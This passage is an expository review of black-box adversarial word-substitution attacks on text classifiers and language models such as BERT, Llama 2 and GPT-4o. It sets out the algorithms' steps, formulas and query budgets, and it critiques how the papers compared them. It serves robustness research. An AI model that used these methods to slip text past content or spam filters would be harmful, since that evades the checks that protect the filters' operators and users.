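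With such loose constraints, some successes are doubtful. In one Yelp review, the Bayesian search changed "the best massage" to "the allright massaging", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. A human reader might also find the new version less than positive. But when Maheshwary and colleagues asked people to classify a sample of their attack's examples from the PWWS space, they classified 94% of the IMDB reviews correctly.

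### Costs outside the query count

The attention weights require labelled data from a similar task. Maheshwary and colleagues trained their network on Yelp to attack IMDB and on IMDB to attack Yelp, both datasets of positive and negative reviews. Someone attacking a propaganda filter might not have such similar data. The loss from omitting the weights would be modest, judging by the IMDB ablation, where hashing alone had a success rate 1.1 points lower and used 132 more queries, though its total was still less than half that of PWWS.

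The attack in *Explain2Attack* (2020) learns word importance from data instead of querying the victim, so its ranking uses no queries however long the text is. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that such methods may be sensitive to the choice of dataset and the quality of the training.

Hashing replaces queries with sentence encodings. A 215-word review with three substitutes per word needs 645 encodings for the ranking alone, more than the 563 queries of an average successful attack on IMDB. Even so, hashing was the fastest of five searches in attacks on BERT using 500 Yelp reviews and WordNet substitutes. It took one hour, compared with 2.5 hours for TextFooler's search, three for PWWS, ten for the genetic algorithm and 72 for the swarm. The saving in time over PWWS was about as large as the saving in queries, though an encoder as slow as the victim could cancel the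 saving in time.

The Bayesian search takes extra time to fit its surrogate. In Lee and colleagues' test against XLNet-large, the attack still took less time than PWWS, but XLNet-large is so big that each avoided query saves a lot of time. Against a small LSTM, which returns predictions quickly, fitting the surrogate could take longer than the queries it replaces. The attacker must also choose an allowance for the final stage, and the team set it separately for different victims, datasets and substitutes.

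### Learning from earlier texts

A developer who attacks thousands of reviews will replace many of the same words repeatedly. BufferSearch ranks words as TextFooler does, but it also stores how much each substitute lowered the victim's confidence so that later attacks can use the results. When a word comes up again, the attack picks a substitute at the edge of the best 30% as a benchmark. It then tries only substitutes whose past results are better than the benchmark's according to a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance. If it has no record of a word, it tries every substitute.

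Lv and colleagues report 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average. Against BERT on MR, the average fell 40%, from 145 queries to 86, and the victim's accuracy under attack was 10.5%, compared with 9.5% for TextFooler. On IMDB, the average fell 28%, from 694 to 502, and accuracy was 11.7%, compared with 11.2%. The reduction was smaller on IMDB, probably because the attack still makes one ranking query per word. An attacker with only one text to change would save very few queries.

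Lv and colleagues also tried one of Berger and colleagues' random searches on IMDB. It used 125 queries but succeeded only 31% of the time, leaving BERT with 62.8% accuracy. Berger and colleagues had found that simple random searches did well on short texts, but this result suggests they do less well on long ones.

*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* also reuses past queries. It fits a logistic regression to earlier successful and unsuccessful attempts to estimate which words are worth replacing. It then narrows down the substitutes by their direction from the original word in the embedding space. If one substitution sharply lowered the victim's confidence, the attack prefers substitutes for the next word that lie in a similar direction.

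Adding these two changes to TextFooler's search reduced the average number of queries from 1,134 to 404 on IMDB and from 357 to 188 on AG News, with almost the same accuracy under attack. On AG News, however, the share of changed words rose from 22.0% to 26.6%. The attack also considered about 100 neighbours per word, whereas TextFooler normally considers 50, so the search spaces probably differed.

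The paper's largest saving, from 6,493 queries to 212 with a genetic algorithm, is even harder to interpret. The figures for the original algorithm come from a different paper, and the new version has a population of about five instead of 60. The smaller population alone could account for much of the saving.

### Finding important words by splitting the text

More recent controlled comparisons have concentrated on reducing the number of queries needed for ranking. The method in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) deletes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose deletion lowers the true class's probability more, and splits it again until one word remains. Finding the first word in a text of W words takes about 2 × log₂(W) queries, which is 16 instead of 256 for a 256-word text. The attack stores the results, so finding the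 next word takes fewer queries.

In 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, the first ten words the splitting method found did not include the top word in the deletion ranking. This may be because words with opposite effects cancel out when they fall in the same half. With the same WordNet replacement step on Yelp, Ghosh and Rusert used 32% fewer queries but lost five points of attack effectiveness.

Belde and colleagues recovered this loss in 2025 by splitting the text only until the remaining part was short, then deleting its words one at a time. On IMDB, their method needed 362 queries, 15% fewer than the 425 needed by the standard deletion ranking. Their abstract reports a saving of up to 25.8%, but that is relative to the halving method, which needed 484.

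Belde and colleagues also limited the number of words an attack could change. The table compares the deletion ranking with a method that splits the text into three parts at each step. Both attacks targeted DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB. The average number of queries over all texts is in brackets.

| Words the attack may change | Deletion ranking | Three-way splitting |
|---|---|---|
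| 3 | 18% (238) | 12% (46) |
| 5 | 27% (247) | 19% (64) |
| 15 | 56% (279) | 41% (133) |
| No limit | 99% (433) | 98% (475) |

With no limit, the two methods had almost the same success rate, and splitting used slightly more queries. With a limit of 15 words, the deletion ranking's success rate was 15 percentage points higher because it was better at finding the words that mattered most. Splitting still used fewer queries per success under every limit. With a limit of five words, it used about 337 queries per success, including those used in failed attacks, while the deletion ranking used about 915.

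## Search when the victim returns only a label

When the victim returns only a label, every text scores either 0 or 1. Greedy and beam search then have almost nothing to rank candidates by, ranking words by deletion leaves nearly all of them tied, and a genetic algorithm selects parents at random.

An attacker learns little from a label because a single change to a correctly classified text rarely flips it. If one change in a hundred does, a query yields about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit if half of all changes do. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *TextHacker* that a few replacements can easily turn an adversarial text back into a correctly classified one. This is why label-only attacks usually start from a text that already fools the victim and work back toward the original.

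### From a random start back to the original

The label-only genetic attack of Maheshwary and colleagues set the pattern:

1. Choose 30% of the positions at random. Replace the words there one at a time with random synonyms, querying after each replacement, until the label flips.
2. Put each original word back separately and query the result. Rank the restorations that leave the text misclassified by how similar they make it to the original.
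3. Restore words in that order, and stop before the correct label returns.
4. Improve the words that are still changed, accepting only misclassified texts.

Suppose "a great and funny film" becomes "a terrific and comical movie", which the victim labels negative. Restoring "film" leaves the label negative. If also restoring either "great" or "funny" would make the label positive again, the attack moves on to step 4 with "a terrific and comical film". The first three steps take at most 3m queries for m changed words, or 18 if the starting text has six changed words.

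Restoring original words accounts for much of the reduction in how many words the attack changes. In an ablation in *HQA-Attack*, random starts changed 31.0% of the words in IMDB reviews. A version that restored words and otherwise picked synonyms at random lowered this to 3.9%, and the full search reached 3.3%.

The random start also determines whether the attack succeeds, because the later steps only improve a text that already fools the victim. Searches with the same starting texts so have the same success rate. In Ye, Chen and colleagues' *LeapAttack*, random starts cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 85.0% to 1.0%, a success rate of about 99%, but against a convolutional network on the same dataset, the starts changed 39% of the words. Researchers therefore compare searches by perturbation rate and similarity to the original after a fixed number of queries.

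This kind of improvement matters more to a developer who wants realistic test cases than to a spammer, whose message has already passed the filter when the random start succeeds.

### How the searches spend their queries

The label-only genetic algorithm keeps 30 misclassified texts and selects parents by their similarity to the original, which a sentence encoder computes without querying the victim. A mutation first puts one original word back. If this restores the correct label, the algorithm tries up to 50 synonyms for that word and keeps the misclassified text closest to the original. Each child can take up to 52 queries, including one to check the text after crossover, so a generation of 29 children can take about 1,500.

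Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, keep only one text. They represent it by a matrix whose i-th row, p_i, is the current word's vector minus the original word's vector. With γ_i as the size of p_i, the search minimizes

−λ₁ × sim(x, x') + λ₂ × Σ‖p_i‖² + λ₃ × Σ|γ_i|

The squared sizes keep substitutes close to the original words, while the plain sizes favor leaving words unchanged. To estimate a gradient, TextHoaxer adds a random matrix, converts each row to the nearest synonym and inserts the resulting words into the original text until the label flips. The search moves in that random direction if the new text is more similar to the original than the current text is, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The attack uses the victim's label only to decide when to stop inserting words, but each insertion takes a query.

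LeapAttack, from much the same team, estimates its gradient from the labels themselves. For each changed word, it tries k = 5 synonyms and sets μ_l to 1 if the text stays misclassified and −1 if it does not. With d_l as the vector from the current word to the l-th synonym and μ̄ as the average label value, the estimate is

g = Σ(μ_l − μ̄)d_l / (k − 1)

The attack then chooses the synonym whose direction is closest to g. If all five queries return the same label, g is zero and the attacker learns no direction. LeapAttack therefore restores original words first, which makes a single replacement more likely to flip the label.

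HQA-Attack also restores words first, but after each restoration it recalculates which word is best to restore next. This can take m(m + 1)/2 queries for m changed words. For each word that remains changed, it queries five random synonyms and keeps the best one that leaves the text misclassified as a *transition word*. It then estimates the direction in which similarity increases by comparing five neighbours of the transition word, which takes no queries. It searches in that direction for a synonym that keeps the text misclassified, so it can often avoid querying all 50 synonyms.

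TextHacker keeps a weight for every substitute at every position. Each step changes up to five low-weight words and queries the victim with the result. If the text still fools the victim, the new words gain 0.5 and the words they replaced lose 1. The position's total weight falls, so the search becomes more likely to change that position again. If the victim returns the correct label, the new words lose 0.5 and the words they replaced gain 1. TextHacker applies this local search to four texts and also recombines them.

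### TextHacker's budget curves

Yu and colleagues measured success on IMDB under different query budgets, counting an attack only if it changed fewer than 25% of the words. This limit makes success rates informative again, because a random starting point can change more words than the limit allows. The table shows the results against BERT at 2,000 queries.

| Search | Access | Success rate | Words changed |
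|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | Scores | 50.9% | 5.0% |
| Particle swarm | Scores | 60.3% | 3.7% |
| Label-only genetic algorithm | Labels | 77.0% | 4.8% |
| TextHoaxer | Labels | 78.8% | 5.1% |
| TextHacker | Labels | 81.5% | 3.4% |

The ordinary genetic algorithm and the swarm had access to the victim's scores, but they succeeded less often than the label-only attacks at every budget up to 2,000 queries. Beyond 2,000, their success rates rose quickly but stayed below TextHacker's.

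Population size explains much of this lag. At 2,000 queries, the ordinary genetic algorithm succeeded on 35.5% of texts with a population of 30 and 88.2% with a population of four. With the smaller population, it beat TextHacker's success rate, although it changed 9.4% of the words. Those searches were run at settings poorly suited to the budget, so the curves don't show that labels guide a search better than scores. On the shorter texts of MR, the swarm slightly outperformed TextHacker against BERT, 74.4% to 73.1%.

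TextHacker's learned weights mainly reduce the number of changed words. Without them, its success rate on IMDB fell only to 79.6%, but the perturbation rate rose from 3.4% to 6.2%.

### What the earlier comparisons held fixed

| Paper | Substitutes | Random start | Query budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues (label-only genetic) | Different for some attacks | Different | None |
| Ye and colleagues (TextHoaxer) | Same | Same method | 1,000 |
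| Ye and colleagues (LeapAttack) | Same | Same method | Main results at convergence |
| Yu and colleagues (TextHacker) | Not stated for all attacks | Not stated for all attacks | 2,000; 500 for entailment |
| *HQA-Attack* | Same | Same method | 1,000 |

The TextHoaxer and HQA-Attack experiments are therefore the best evidence about the search itself. In the TextHoaxer experiment, Ye and colleagues also ran older score-based searches from the same random starts, but gave them only labels. On MR against BERT, TextFooler's search ended with 16.3% of the words changed, PWWS with 16.1%, the label-only genetic algorithm with 14.5% and TextHoaxer with 11.9%.

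The ranking of the searches changes when they are allowed more queries. At 1,000 queries, TextHoaxer produced texts closer to the original than the genetic algorithm did on all five classification datasets against BERT. In the LeapAttack paper, Ye and colleagues let each search run until it stopped improving, and the genetic algorithm did better than TextHoaxer on four of the five datasets. The genetic algorithm needed up to 10,431 queries, while LeapAttack needed at most 2,908 and produced better texts than either.

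*HQA-Attack* reports that its search had the highest similarity and the lowest perturbation rate on every classification dataset at 1,000 queries. On MR against BERT, it changed 11.1% of the words, compared with 14.6% for LeapAttack. But LeapAttack's paper reports 10.4% after about 750 queries, which would give LeapAttack the lower perturbation rate. HQA-Attack would still have the higher similarity, 74.2% to 68.0%.

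The choice of measure can also favour one method over another. TextHoaxer guides its search with the same sentence encoder that researchers use to measure the final similarity, while TextHacker searches without it. On IMDB, TextHacker changed fewer words than TextHoaxer but had lower similarity (82.3% compared with 85.8%).

### LBA: rejecting candidates before querying them

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tries to save queries by evaluating each candidate before sending it to the victim. The attack adapts Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a way to draw samples from a distribution too complicated to sample directly. The method proposes a random change and usually accepts it if it makes the result more probable under the target distribution. It sometimes accepts a less probable result too, which helps it escape local optima.

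LBA works as follows:

1. Create a misclassified text by random replacement and restore some of the original words. Only the positions that still differ can change later.
2. Choose one of these positions at random and propose a random synonym for it.
3. Calculate the candidate's acceptance rate without querying the victim.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and a set maximum, β. If the acceptance rate does not exceed it, discard the candidate and return to step 2.
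5. Otherwise, make the candidate the current text and query it. If the victim misclassifies it, restore more original words where possible and record which positions helped to change the label.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

For a current text c and a candidate c', the acceptance rate is

α = min(1, [π(c') × g(c | c')] / [π(c) × g(c' | c)])

The target function π multiplies two estimates, A and Q. A is the estimated power to flip the label:

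A(c') = e^(f_j) / Σ_t e^(f_t)

where j is the position just changed and f_j counts how often that position has appeared among the changes that flipped the label. Q measures text quality as a weighted sum: 0.25 for similarity to the original, 0.50 for the reduction in changed words since the start, 0.15 for grammar and 0.10 for perplexity. The function g adds a small adjustment based on similarity.

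Suppose the current text has A = 0.4 and Q = 0.6, and the candidate has A = 0.2 and the same Q. If we ignore g, the acceptance rate is 0.12/0.24 = 0.5. If β is 1, LBA discards the candidate half the time without querying the victim.

Some details of the published formulas are doubtful. If f_j is a raw count, as the definition implies, a position with ten more recorded flips than another gets about 22,000 times as much weight, and the search would almost stop accepting changes at the position with fewer flips. The perplexity term increases as the wording becomes more awkward, so adding it to Q rewards awkward wording. This may be a misprint, and the term has a small weight.

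Guo and colleagues argue that sampling can cover all combinations of positions, whereas earlier searches settle one position after another. But LBA can change only the positions that its random start changed. If the start changes three words of the toy review, LBA can reach at most 4^3 − 1 = 63 of the 1,048,575 changed versions. LeapAttack and TextHacker can also change the same word repeatedly, so the criticism of earlier searches does not apply to all of them.

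### LBA's results against BERT

Guo and colleagues attacked 500 texts from each of four datasets. They set three query budgets per dataset, based on the average number of queries TextFooler needs, and counted the queries for the random start toward each budget. The table gives the share of words changed at the smallest and largest budgets. All five label-only attacks have the same success rate because they used the same initialization method.

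| Dataset | Budget | Success rate | Genetic | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 15.8% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 25.4% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 14.3% |
| AG News | 300 | 87.7% | 29.0% | 17.7% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 34.2% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
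| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 20.2% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 22.9% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 17.9% | 4.2% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 18.8% | 8.8% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 3.7% |

LBA's lead is largest at small budgets and on long texts. At the smallest budgets, it changed an average of 48% fewer words than TextHoaxer according to the table, although Guo and colleagues report a 56% reduction against the second-best method. At the largest budgets on MR and AG News, its similarity scores were almost the same as HQA-Attack's (0.874 for both on MR).

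The attacks share an initialization method and budgets, but Guo and colleagues do not say whether they all used the same synonym sets. The identical success rates suggest that at least the starting texts were the same. The comparison also leaves out TextHacker, the earlier attack that learns most directly from label flips. Half of LBA's quality score rewards changing fewer words, while HQA-Attack mainly optimizes for similarity, so comparing them by perturbation rate favours LBA.

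An ablation on MR suggests that the flip counts are not the main reason for LBA's lead. LBA changed 16.6% of the words with the quality score alone, 19.6% with the flip counts alone, and 14.0% with both. Guo and colleagues describe this as a test at 100 queries, but the figures for the full method match their results at 50. If the budget was 50, each reduced version still changed fewer words than TextHoaxer, which changed 21.6%. In that case, some of the lead must come from other parts of the method, such as repeatedly restoring original words.

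LBA also did better than TextFooler, which had access to the victim's scores. At 1,000 queries on IMDB, TextFooler fooled BERT on 75.0% of texts and changed 5.4% of the words, while LBA fooled it on 93.3% and changed 3.7%. TextFooler never restores a word, so adding a restoration stage might narrow the gap in changed words.

The query counts don't include the computation used to judge candidates. LBA runs a sentence encoder, a grammar checker and GPT-2 even on candidates it discards, and Guo and colleagues report no running times.

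### Larger victims and human readers

Guo and colleagues also attacked three larger language models, all now several generations old, using only the smallest query budgets. The table compares the share of words changed by LBA with the share changed by the best of TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack.

| Victim | MR: success | MR: best other | MR: LBA | Yelp: success | Yelp: best other | Yelp: LBA |
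|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 89.6% | 21.0% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 27.9% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96.6% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 23.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 31.8% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 31.4% | 22.3% |

The paper identifies the GPT-4o victim as "GPT-4o-mini-tts", the name of a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model the team attacked. On Yelp, random starts fooled this victim on only about half the reviews within 200 queries, compared with 97.1% for BERT. LBA's sampling cannot raise that success rate because it begins only after a random start succeeds.

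Ten volunteers classified adversarial examples that the attacks had produced against BERT at the middle budgets, with 50 per attack from MR and 50 from IMDB. They gave LBA's examples the original label 70.4% of the time on MR and 90.6% on IMDB, the highest rates among the five attacks. The next-highest rates were 67.5% and 88.6%, but these differences are too small to be reliable with 50 texts. Even LBA's small changes can produce nonsense, as in a restaurant review where it fooled Llama 2 partly by changing "top notch" service to "top buttocks".
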